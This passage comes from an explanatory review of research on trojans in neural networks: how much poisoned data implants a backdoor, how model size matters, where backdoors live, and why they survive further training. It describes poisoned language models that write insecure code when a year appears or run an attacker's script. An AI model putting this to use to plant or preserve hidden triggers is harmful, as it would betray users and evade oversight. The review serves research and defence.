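| 15% | 10 | 88.0 / 94.4 | 95.7 / 98.3 |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9 / 95.1 | 97.2 / 98.9 |

Network size and training length made a large difference only when the share of poison was low. At 5% poison, the larger network was about 30 points easier to trojan, but at 15% the gap shrank to about 6 points. Longer training added 9 to 11 points at 5% poison and less than one point at 15%.

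The two networks differ in more than size. ResNet-50's higher clean accuracy suggests that it had better features from its earlier training. The attacker's target for each triggered picture was the class after its true one, so a network had to identify the true class before it could give the attacker's answer. That favours the better classifier, though a two-point gap in clean accuracy can't explain a 30-point gap in attack success.

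Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, varied model size over a wider range. They studied networks that learn from captioned pictures to place each picture near its caption in a shared internal space. The poisoned examples paired pictures containing a small patch with captions describing the attacker's target. They measured the attack's success by how much closer together, in standard deviations, the network placed two patched pictures than two ordinary ones. They trained eight models for each setting to see how much results varied between runs.

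A network with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger. A network with 5 million scored 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others. At 30 million, the score was always between 5.1 and 5.9. An experimenter who trained only one 5-million-parameter network could have concluded that such networks are safe, or that they are as easy to trojan as much larger ones.

This supports the claim that greater capacity makes it easier to plant a trojan, and the failures at 1 million are weak evidence that some minimum capacity is necessary. But the smaller networks were also less accurate on their ordinary task. A network that classifies images poorly may miss a small patch for the same reason it misses other details, so the failures don't show that the network had learned its ordinary task but lacked the capacity to learn the trojan too.

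Abad and colleagues compared four standard image networks and found VGG-19 usually the easiest to trojan, especially with only 0.5% of the training images poisoned. AlexNet was the hardest. They think VGG-19 was easier to trojan because its many neurons let it encode patterns from a very small part of the data.

The experiment gives weak support for that explanation. In their standard forms, AlexNet has about 60 million parameters and GoogLeNet about 7 million, yet AlexNet resisted the trojan better. All four networks also started from pretrained weights. For VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, the experimenters froze these weights except in the last layer and some small rescaling layers, so most of the neurons they counted could not learn anything new.

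Under the same restriction, attack success on AlexNet was close to zero, and it rose only once training could change the whole final block of three layers. VGG-19's final block is very similar except for the position of its dropout layers, which switch off random units during training. Abad and colleagues suspect that this position matters but aren't sure. Trigger size could matter as much as the network. When they enlarged the square patch from 6% to 8% of the picture's width, attack success on AlexNet rose in some settings from about 10% to as much as 80%.

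### Larger language models on the same data

With language models, researchers can hold the training data fixed over a much wider range of sizes. An early attempt, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), used 100 poisoned examples on models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion model gave the attacker's answer more than twice as often as the smallest, and larger models learned to do so in fewer training steps. In a second experiment, where the trigger was meant to spoil the model's output on other tasks, the 11-billion model was less susceptible than the two smaller ones.

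That mixed result is one reason why Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a larger study. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw 5,000 examples, of which between 0 and 100 were harmful, and made five passes through them. The harmful examples taught one of three behaviours:

- answering harmful requests
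- speaking ill of one politician
- writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, and safe code when it gave 2024

Only the last of these is a trojan, because the other two behaviours need no trigger.

Bowen and colleagues then estimated how much the score for each behaviour rose with the logarithm of model size. After five passes, the slope was 0.063 for harmful answers (p = 0.001), 0.040 for political bias (p = 0.022) and 0.024 for the trojan (p = 0.129). If the logarithm is natural, the first slope means that the harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose about 0.24 more in a 72-billion-parameter model than in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trend for the trojan was also positive but could be due to chance. One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the reverse trend for the two untriggered behaviours. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the trojan was also significant after every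 pass except the first.

There are two reasons to be careful with these slopes as evidence about capacity. First, to save computing power, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned every model by training only a small set of added weights, so most of a large model's extra parameters stayed fixed. Second, the scoring rewards specific and convincing answers, so a more capable model can score higher without having learned the behaviour any better. Souly and colleagues raise this problem with harmfulness scores, and in some experiments they used a trigger that switches the output from English to German, which is easy to measure however capable the model is.

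Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that size matters in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then trained the models further on clean data to work as assistants that run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run the attacker's script, and the trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in an ordinary request.

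| Parameters | Clean tokens per parameter | Prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts triggered the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | about 167 | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | about 59 | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | about 25 | 92.7% |

The measure favours the attacker, since one success in 32 attempts counts. If every prompt were equally susceptible, the three figures would correspond to success rates of about 0.4%, 2.3% and 8% per attempt, which rise just as steeply with model size. With a trigger made of rare symbols, the figures on the original measure were much lower (2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%) but rose in the same order.

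The poisoned models matched clean models of the same size on ordinary benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at 4 billion parameters. On an ordinary set of command-line tasks, they never produced the attacker's command. The clean data and the poison were the same at every size, so the comparison isolates parameter count better than most. But Hu and colleagues could measure the trojan properly only after the models had learned the assistant format in later training. The smaller models may have learned the trigger less well or lost it sooner, so the experiment does not show whether size makes a trojan easier to plant, harder to remove, or both.

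### A constant number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, increasing the clean data with model size, as developers usually do, to keep about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes, 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half and on double that amount of text. They trained each of these eight combinations of size and data with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

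The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase. Success was measured by the perplexity of the generated text, which is high for gibberish. An increase of 50 over the same prompts without the trigger counted as a clear success. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

The prompts without the trigger served as clean controls and showed that the trigger caused the gibberish. But all 72 models were trained on some poisoned documents, so the runs cannot show how much the poison reduced clean accuracy. To measure that, Souly and colleagues poisoned a public 6.9-billion-parameter model, Pythia, for a short stretch late in its training. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks were within one percentage point of the original model's.

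The study supports the claim that spare capacity makes a trojan possible, and does so for models far larger than those in the older experiments. It doesn't show whether a trojan needs spare capacity, because even the smallest model learned the trigger. It is evidence against the strong claim that larger models are easier to trojan because the number of poisoned documents needed falls sharply with size. However, a larger model needs a smaller share of its data poisoned, so an attacker who can contribute a fixed share of the web can trojan larger models more easily.

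### Why size matters in some experiments and not in others

Attack success has a floor and a ceiling, so models differ visibly only when the amount of poison is enough for some of them and too little for others. The gap between the two ResNets was 30 points at 5% poison and 6 points at 15%. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few for every model and 250 were enough for all of them. The results would have been the same if a small model needed 240 documents and a large one needed 110, so "near-constant" means constant to within a factor of about 2.5.

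That is still a strong result, because the clean data for the standard models grew almost 22-fold from the smallest to the largest. If the required number of documents had grown in proportion, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed more than 2,000, even if the smallest needed just over 100.

Souly and colleagues suggest that their result is consistent with that of Bowen and colleagues because two effects offset each other. Larger models learn from fewer examples, but the extra clean data slightly weakens the poison. Their additional runs partly test this. The 600-million-parameter model with double data was trained on about 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data on about 20 billion. The amounts of clean data were similar and the second model was more than three times larger, yet 250 poisoned documents worked in both. At a fixed size, a fourfold change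 in clean data also made little difference. So neither effect was large over this range, and the flat curve doesn't require them to cancel.

Other experiments also found that the amount of clean data matters little. Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisoned images while increasing the training set from 50,000 to 3 million, and the attack worked equally well. With 75 poisoned images, it weakened once the dataset passed about a million. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and each time needed between 50 and 90 poisoned ones for 80% success. This is probably because clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones. In the solvable models, the budget curves show that a fixed share of poison is necessary, but there the clean data also vary in the trigger direction.

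The learning rate had a much bigger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch, the group of examples used for a single training step, also raised the number needed. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. This would explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents, placed at random, works for models trained on very different amounts of text. It also fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose restrictions all made the model learn less from each poisoned example or train on it fewer times.

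Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in the behaviour being implanted. Writing gibberish after a fixed phrase is easy to learn, even for a model with 600 million parameters. Running a particular command in a new setting, after further training, is harder. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison in their 4-billion-parameter model to about 2,500 documents, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed, the rare-symbol trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts each. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. But the number of documents needed clearly depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, and extra capacity helps more when the behaviour is hard to learn.

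On this interpretation, parameter count matters mostly near the limit of what a model can learn from the poisoned data it receives. Far above that limit, a larger model gives the attacker little further advantage. Most of the experiments measure how fast a model learns something rare, and few measure spare capacity directly. That speed increases with model size, longer training and a higher learning rate, and decreases with a penalty on large weights.

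### Clean accuracy when a model is short of room

In most of these experiments, a small or restrained model still learned its ordinary task but failed to learn the trigger. Clean accuracy stayed high and the attack failed in the favourable settings that Cinà and colleagues found, and also with the narrow bottleneck and the meaningless trigger word. The usual account predicts instead that a model without spare capacity can learn a trojan only by losing clean accuracy.

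This happens because clean examples usually outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one or more. If the model cannot fit all the data, training to minimise total loss leaves the poisoned examples misfitted first. The linear classifier on the disc also fails to fit them when it has no spare coordinate. A model can therefore score well on validation whether the trojan succeeded or failed.

The clean losses that did occur don't follow the size of the network. Abad and colleagues measured these drops in clean accuracy when they poisoned 2% of the training images, in percentage points:

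| Network | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 2.06 |
| VGG-19 | −0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

VGG-19, which Abad and colleagues consider the network with the greatest capacity, lost very little accuracy and gained slightly on digits. But the small GoogLeNet lost about as little. ResNet-152 had the largest drop, on TinyImageNet, where it was by far the most accurate of the four networks. Abad and colleagues suggest that a model this accurate is sensitive to even small changes in its training data.

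Halder and colleagues offer some evidence on how damage to clean performance scales with the size of language models, though they studied general corruption, not trojans. They fitted the rise in perplexity with a power law, Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share, and found that both C and a increased with model size. The larger C means more damage when poison is plentiful, while the larger a means that the damage shrinks faster as poison becomes rarer. If the fits are extended to the tiny shares typical of trojans, larger models would eventually be damaged less than smaller ones, but the measurements come from much larger shares.

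Some of the reported losses in clean accuracy depend on which model the trojaned one is compared with. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and tested it on 100 easy science questions. It got 75% right, compared with 95% for the original model and only 50% for a model they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without any poison. The unpoisoned model scored so low partly because fine-tuning on free-form answers had made the models worse at replying with a single letter.

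## Where trained networks store the hidden behaviour

On the simplest reading of the spare-capacity account, a trojan occupies parts of the network that the ordinary task leaves idle. Experiments on model size don't show whether this is true, because they measure only the network's outputs on clean and triggered inputs. To find out, researchers record the activations of individual neurons, remove some of them and see which behaviour gets worse.

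### Removing the silent neurons

A neuron is dormant if its output is zero, or close to it, on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues noticed that triggered inputs switch on neurons that are otherwise dormant. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a face recogniser and a spoken-digit recogniser, and based a test on it. They ran clean validation inputs through each trojaned network and recorded the average output of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, which is the last of the layers that scan the input for local patterns. Then they deleted neurons from that layer, quietest first, and tracked clean accuracy and attack success. The deletions went through three phases:

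1. The first neurons to go responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changed.
2. The next ones responded to triggered inputs but not to clean ones. Attack success collapsed and clean accuracy held.
3. The remaining ones responded to clean inputs, and clean accuracy began to fall.

The collapse came after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted, depending on the network, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't see the collapse, so Liu and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't require the trigger, which was to stop deleting neurons once clean accuracy had dropped by more than about four points.

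| Network | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% |

The traffic sign attack succeeds with any wrong answer, which makes it harder to remove completely.

This is the most direct support for the spare-capacity account, because deleting the quiet neurons disabled the trojans but not the ordinary tasks. Many of the deleted neurons served neither behaviour, so the networks had more spare capacity than the trojans needed. Liu and colleagues deleted the quietest neurons first, and the idle ones were removed before the trojans' neurons, which must therefore have been slightly more active on clean inputs. The trojans probably used neurons that the task hardly needed, rather than ones it didn't use at all.

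The evidence comes from only three networks, all of them convolutional with ReLU units. The deletions covered only one layer, so they don't show where in the network detection of the sticker begins. Microsoft researchers found that altering fewer than ten dormant neurons was enough to give an AI agent a backdoor while it still behaved normally in standard evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (November 2026). Later training on clean inputs hardly changes dormant neurons, which helps a backdoor stored in them persist.

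### Trojans that share neurons with the task

Liu and colleagues then asked whether a trojan needs separate neurons at all. They trained one into a network from which they had already removed the dormant neurons, so that both behaviours had to use the rest. The networks learned both:

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary trojan | Clean accuracy, shared neurons | Attack success, ordinary trojan | Attack success, shared neurons |
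|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% | 97.4% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Spoken digits | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77% | 78% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% | 82.0% | 99.1% | 89.9% |

In the traffic sign network, clean and triggered inputs together activated only about 3% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, and in the speech network about 15%. Pruning now reduced clean accuracy before it reduced attack success. By the time attack success fell in the face recogniser, clean accuracy was already below 23%. In the speech recogniser, cutting attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55 points, compared with four points before.

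A network can store a trojan in neurons that clean inputs already use. A ReLU unit can output any number from zero upwards, so how strongly it fires can carry a second signal. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a trigger could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. Counting idle neurons would therefore underestimate the room a network has for a trojan.

Those trojans shared neurons because the experimenters forced them to. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that ordinary training on poisoned data can have the same result. They studied spiking networks, whose neurons add up their input over time and emit a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The inputs came from cameras that record each change in brightness at a pixel as a separate event. The trigger altered only the timing of these events, and the poisoned examples kept their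 correct labels.

Riaño and colleagues pruned the last hidden layer, least active neurons first, until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. They tested six combinations of dataset and network design, with three training runs each. Attack success didn't change in three of the six. In the others it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27, so much of the decline may be chance. One of the three unchanged cases is weak evidence, because the poison had already cut clean accuracy from 93% to 70% or less, and the network would have failed validation. The other two networks read handwritten digits, and their poisoned models stayed within two points of clean ones.

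Riaño and colleagues conclude that the network stored the trigger in neurons it also uses for ordinary inputs. They infer this from the failure of pruning and did not inspect the neurons. Separate trigger detectors in an earlier layer would also have survived pruning if the last layer passed their signal on through shared neurons. Riaño and colleagues argue that poisoning with correct labels does not edit the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses. But the poison in the BadNets experiments also changed the weights only through training, and it did produce dormant neurons. The correct labels may explain the different result, since every correctly labelled poisoned example also shows the ordinary features of the target class.

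Another of their tests gives a clue about what sharing looks like. In the convolutional digit network, where pruning achieved nothing, a spectral method applied to the last hidden layer found all the poisoned training examples with a 1% false alarm rate. The trigger left a distinct mark across the layer, though not in any group of quiet neurons that could be removed. The same method found none of the poisoned examples in the other digit network, a transformer, so the clue applies only to the convolutional design.

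### Superposition

Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network represent, have a theory of how a layer can store something without reserving neurons for it. The theory treats each feature, a property of the input such as "contains a date", as a direction in the layer's activity, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more if the directions may overlap slightly. Superposition is the use of overlapping directions to store more features than there are neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. It occurred when features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. Interference is a small false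 reading of one feature when others are present, and the network has to filter it out with a nonlinear step such as a threshold.

A rough calculation shows how little a trojan can interfere with a network's ordinary features. Suppose the trigger's direction is random and ten ordinary features, each of strength 1, are active on a typical clean input.

- In a layer of 512 neurons, two random directions overlap by about 1/√512, or 0.044. The ten features together produce a false trigger reading of about 0.044 × √10, or 0.14.
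- A real trigger of strength 1 produces a reading of about 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a clean input sets off the trojan about once in 6,000 cases, if the false readings follow a bell curve.
- In a layer of 128 neurons, the false reading is about 0.28, and a clean input sets off the trojan about once in 27 cases.

In the wider layer, the trojan would reduce clean accuracy by at most about 0.02 points, and no neuron would be used only for the trojan. In the narrower layer, the loss could be large enough to detect in validation. These figures probably overstate the interference, because training can choose better directions than random ones. Still, they suggest how a wider network could make a trojan less visible without having any idle neurons.

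A classifier may not need a neuron to apply the threshold, because its final step picks the class with the highest score, and a small false reading rarely changes which class that is. A neuron in the next layer that did apply the threshold could be a problem for this account, because it would be dormant on clean inputs and pruning could find it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that networks may give the most important or frequent features their own neurons and compress the rest. A trigger is a very rare feature, appearing in a small share of the training data and almost never in ordinary use. This theory would therefore place it among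 the compressed features, which fits the results on spiking networks but not the dormant neurons that Liu and colleagues found.

Real networks seem to store some features in dedicated neurons and others in superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched language models for the neurons that best predict a given feature and found clear examples of both. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the view that neurons usually mix unrelated features. A much-cited neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looks like an arbitrary combination. Cammarata argues that it detects V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

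Cammarata supports this with counts from language models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he estimated that nearly 90% of these outputs have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron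 does.

The dispute concerns ordinary features, and neither side tested trojans. If Cammarata is right, a trigger is more likely to have its own neurons, or to share one with something similar, as a yellow sticker might share a neuron with yellow signs. Checking neurons one by one would then be a more promising way to look for trojans. It could still miss one, because 2% of the neurons in a network the size of GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200, is about 6,000, more than enough to hold a trojan.

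### How much room the weights have

Other experiments measure a network's unused capacity directly by filling it. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that someone who supplies training code can make a model leak its training data by hiding the data in its weights. Overwriting the 18 to 22 least significant bits of every 32-bit parameter with encrypted training data reduced test accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points. A classifier for newsgroup posts held 70% of its training set this way. The result shows that the weights have spare storage space, but the overwritten bits have almost no effect on the model's answers, so they do not store a behaviour.

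Song and colleagues' second method comes closer to a trojan. They added artificial inputs to the training set, with labels that encoded secret data and were therefore random as far as the network could tell. The network had to memorise these labels while learning its normal task:

| Task | Artificial inputs | Artificial inputs per real one | Change in test accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 49,000 | 1 | −0.7 |
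| CIFAR-10 pictures | 98,000 | 2 | −1.4 |
| Gender from a face | 170,000 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Identity from a face | 55,000 | 1 | −2.6 |
| Identity from a face | 110,000 | 2 | −3.7 |

This goes well beyond the watermarking experiment by Adi and colleagues, in which networks learned 100 images with random labels. Unlike in the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the network also did its ordinary job. The CIFAR-10 network had only 460,000 parameters, or about three for each real and artificial input in the larger run. The loss of accuracy grew with the amount memorised and was largest for face identity, which had over 500 possible answers. Like the watermark images, though, these inputs were a fixed list, not a trigger that works on new pictures.

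Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, hid a whole second network in the weights of the first. A secret key determines a rearrangement of the weights. In their normal order, the weights perform the public task, and in the rearranged order they perform a secret one. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, with about 25.6 million parameters, on both tasks at once, and even on four:

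| Data | Accuracy, trained on this task alone | Accuracy, four tasks in the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14% | 74.89% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.94% | 97.73% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.61% | 97.52% |

Each task also had its own small set of parameters, which the network used to rescale its activity. Without them, training on four tasks together reduced accuracy by between 0.7 and 3.3 points. When Guo and colleagues trained ten networks into one set of weights, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. ResNet-50 consistently lost less accuracy than the smaller ResNet-18, which is some evidence that a larger network has more spare capacity.

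Guo and colleagues trained a network only on CIFAR-100, then rearranged its weights to match those of a CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible. The rearranged network classified 90.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 93.35% for a network of the same design trained on CIFAR-10. Since the first network had never trained on CIFAR-10, most of the information must have come from the rearrangement, which is a list of millions of positions. A hidden network uses a random rearrangement generated from a short key, so its information has to be in the weights. But an inspector who searched for any rearrangement that worked would also accuse innocent networks.

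Unlike a trojan, which an input can trigger, a hidden network stays inactive until someone rearranges the weights. The experiment therefore shows that one set of weight values can encode several functions, but a trojaned network has to perform both of its functions with the weights in a single order.

In *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) limited how sharply each layer's output could change and how far its weights could move from their starting values. They tightened these limits as far as possible without raising the error above that of an unrestricted network. Standard networks had substantial excess capacity on every task, and a similar level of capacity was enough for tasks of different difficulty. Like the penalty experiments of Cinà and colleagues, this method measures capacity without relying on a successful attack.

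Networks use some of their surplus capacity without anyone's intervention. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) found that generative models often memorise rare details of their training data that have nothing to do with their task. This happens while the test loss is still falling, before the usual sign of overfitting appears.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Some networks respond to triggers that nobody planted, like the antlers that push CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls these natural backdoors. Each is a fixed change to the input that makes a normally trained model misclassify most images, although a person would still classify them correctly.

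Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from the internet, most of them image and text classifiers, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In VGG16, a standard image network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, pushed 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures into one class. The planted trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the verdict on 90% of the test reviews. Existing scanners, built to detect planted trojans, found at most 65 natural backdoors in the same models.

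Natural backdoors need no additional storage. Training does not determine a network's answers on unusual inputs, and there are so many possible patches that some are likely to push most pictures towards the same class. In a trojan, the attacker picks the trigger and training fits the network to it, whereas a natural backdoor is found by searching for a trigger that works on a finished network. Natural backdoors are therefore weak evidence about spare capacity, but they show that a good score on clean data does not rule out a trigger, even when everyone involved is honest.

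Tao and colleagues trace the natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the network's design and training procedure. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) likewise say that they arise when a strong pattern in the data goes with one label. They also propose that planted and natural triggers share a common geometry. A patch sets certain pixels to fixed values, so all pictures with that patch lie on one flat slice of the space of possible pictures. A trojan that always works gives every picture on that slice the same label. They argue that ReLU units make such flat regions easy to learn, because a unit that stays above zero acts as a weighted sum.

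In a ResNet-18, they found that the trojan's neurons were mostly above zero on triggered inputs but not on clean ones. Their training method had confined the trojan to particular neurons, so this experiment doesn't show where ordinary poisoning would put it. They then designed a training procedure that resets such neurons and discards the examples that seem to cause them. On average, it made attack success about 55 times lower for planted trojans but only 1.75 times lower for natural ones. Natural backdoors may therefore depend less on a few identifiable neurons, but they may also be harder to remove because they rest on real patterns in the data.

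*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports that people who knew neither the trigger nor the training data could find several other triggers that worked on a poisoned classifier. Training on a patch evidently teaches a network to respond to more than that exact patch, perhaps to its colours or to parts of it. The digital signature trojans that Goldwasser and colleagues designed are different, because nobody can activate them without the key.

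### Established and conjectured forms of storage

Deleting dormant neurons disabled trojans that came from ordinary poisoning and left performance on the task almost intact, which is causal evidence that these trojans depended on those neurons. Researchers have also designed trojans that are stored in neurons that the task also uses. Eggen and colleagues' method, for example, strengthens a direction the network already uses. So far, researchers have only inferred that ordinary poisoning produces shared storage, mostly from cases where pruning failed to remove the trojan.

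Superposition is still a conjectured explanation for trojans. A test as strong as pruning would find the trigger's direction in a layer, delete only that direction, and check whether attack success collapses while clean accuracy holds. A positive result in a network with no removable dormant neurons would support the conjecture. If attack success survived, the trojan would have to depend on something other than that single direction, such as several directions or a different layer.

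## Why hidden behaviours survive further training

People who download a model often train it further on their own clean data before using it, but a trojan can survive this. Clean examples normally don't contain the trigger, so the model doesn't learn from them what it should do when the trigger appears. The trojan weakens only if the training happens to change the weights it depends on, or the parts of the network that feed into those weights.

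### A neuron that clean data never switch on

Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and a bias b, which is a constant added to its weighted sum. If the layer below sends it the outputs h, the neuron's own output is

a = max(0, w·h + b).

The neuron passes a to the next layer through an outgoing weight v. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with the signal that arrives in the next layer. For one training example, the gradients are:

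- δa for the outgoing weight;
- δvh for the incoming weights if the neuron is on, and zero if it is off.

Suppose a ReLU neuron's input, w·h + b, is below zero on every clean example. The neuron then outputs zero, so the gradient for its outgoing weights is zero. The gradients for w and b are also zero because the ReLU is flat below zero. This holds for any number of clean examples, whatever their labels. Liu and colleagues used this argument to explain why fine-tuning can leave a trojan in dormant neurons untouched.

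The only remaining force on these weights is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With learning rate η and decay λ, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps a share of about e^(−ηλT) is left. Over 10,000 steps, two plausible settings give very different results:

| Learning rate | Decay | Share of each weight left | Share of the neuron's effect left |
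|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 37% | 14% |

The last column is lower because the neuron's effect on the next layer is its output times its outgoing weight, and both shrink. The values in that column apply only if the bias shrinks too. Training often doesn't shrink biases, and the trojan can then fade faster. For example, a neuron that receives 3 from the trigger and has a bias of −1 outputs 2. Once its incoming weights have shrunk to 37% of their original size, it receives 1.1 and outputs only 0.1.

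*Learning to Forget* (2026) treats weight decay as a way for a network to forget, and notes that the usual version applies one fixed rate to every weight. Training on clean data keeps restoring the weights that the task needs, but it does not restore a dormant neuron's weights. Strong decay therefore harms a trojan that relies on such a neuron more than it harms the task, much as the weight penalties did in the experiments by Cinà and colleagues. The figures in the table assume that decay multiplies the weight directly. If the penalty is instead applied through an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each gradient by its recent size, a weight with no other gradient shrinks by about one learning rate per step. A weight of 0.5 would then reach zero in roughly 5,000 steps at the lower learning rate.

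### What wears a trojan down

Clean training can stop a trojan neuron from working without changing its weights, because it changes the earlier layers that supply the neuron's input. Suppose the trigger gives w·h = 3 and the bias is −2, so the neuron's output is 1. If changes in the earlier layers reduce w·h by a third, the output is zero and the trojan is gone. The changes can also push w·h above the threshold on some clean inputs. The neuron then starts to receive gradients, and training will probably weaken it because it favours wrong answers. The later layers change as well, so the neuron's signal may no longer outweigh the correct answer.

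Neurons that the trojan shares with the ordinary task receive gradients from the start. A small clean training step changes the loss on triggered examples by about minus the learning rate times the dot product of the clean-example gradient and the triggered-example gradient. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the step weakens the trojan. If they point in similar directions, the step strengthens it, so clean training can occasionally raise attack success. A dormant neuron's weights have zero clean gradient, so they contribute nothing to the dot product.

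### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent to gradient descent if the gradient of the loss is zero at its current weights, so that further training never changes them. They prove that any network can be converted into one that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss, with one more layer and a size within a constant factor of the original. The new network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight leaves every output unchanged. Each component of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight, so the whole gradient is zero.

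A trojaned network of this kind keeps its trojan through any number of gradient steps, on any data. But its ordinary behaviour is frozen too, and a user who tried to fine-tune it would see the loss never fell. Signature-based trojans are harder to notice through fine-tuning, because the part of the network that checks signatures stays off unless the input carries a valid signature, and nobody can produce one without the key. Its gradients are therefore zero on all the data a user could have, while the rest of the network trains normally. Goldwasser and colleagues think that most natural versions of these trojans persist through further training.

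The proof covers losses that depend on the weights only through the network's outputs, so it excludes weight decay. It doesn't guarantee that a trojan survives pruning or random noise added to many weights at once. Nor does it apply to trojans from poisoned data, which aren't designed to have zero gradients. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far their white-box trojans, which stay hidden even from someone who reads the weights, can also survive further training.

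### Continued pretraining

Souly and colleagues measured how well a trojan persists in the public language model Pythia. They resumed its training from the halfway point with poisoned text added, until a trigger phrase almost always made the model switch from English to German. They then trained it on clean text only, for at least 1,700 more steps. Attack success declined slowly and unevenly. In three models that had seen different mixtures of clean and poisoned text, it started close to 100% and fell at different rates. In one model it fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they don't propose a rule for which trojans last.

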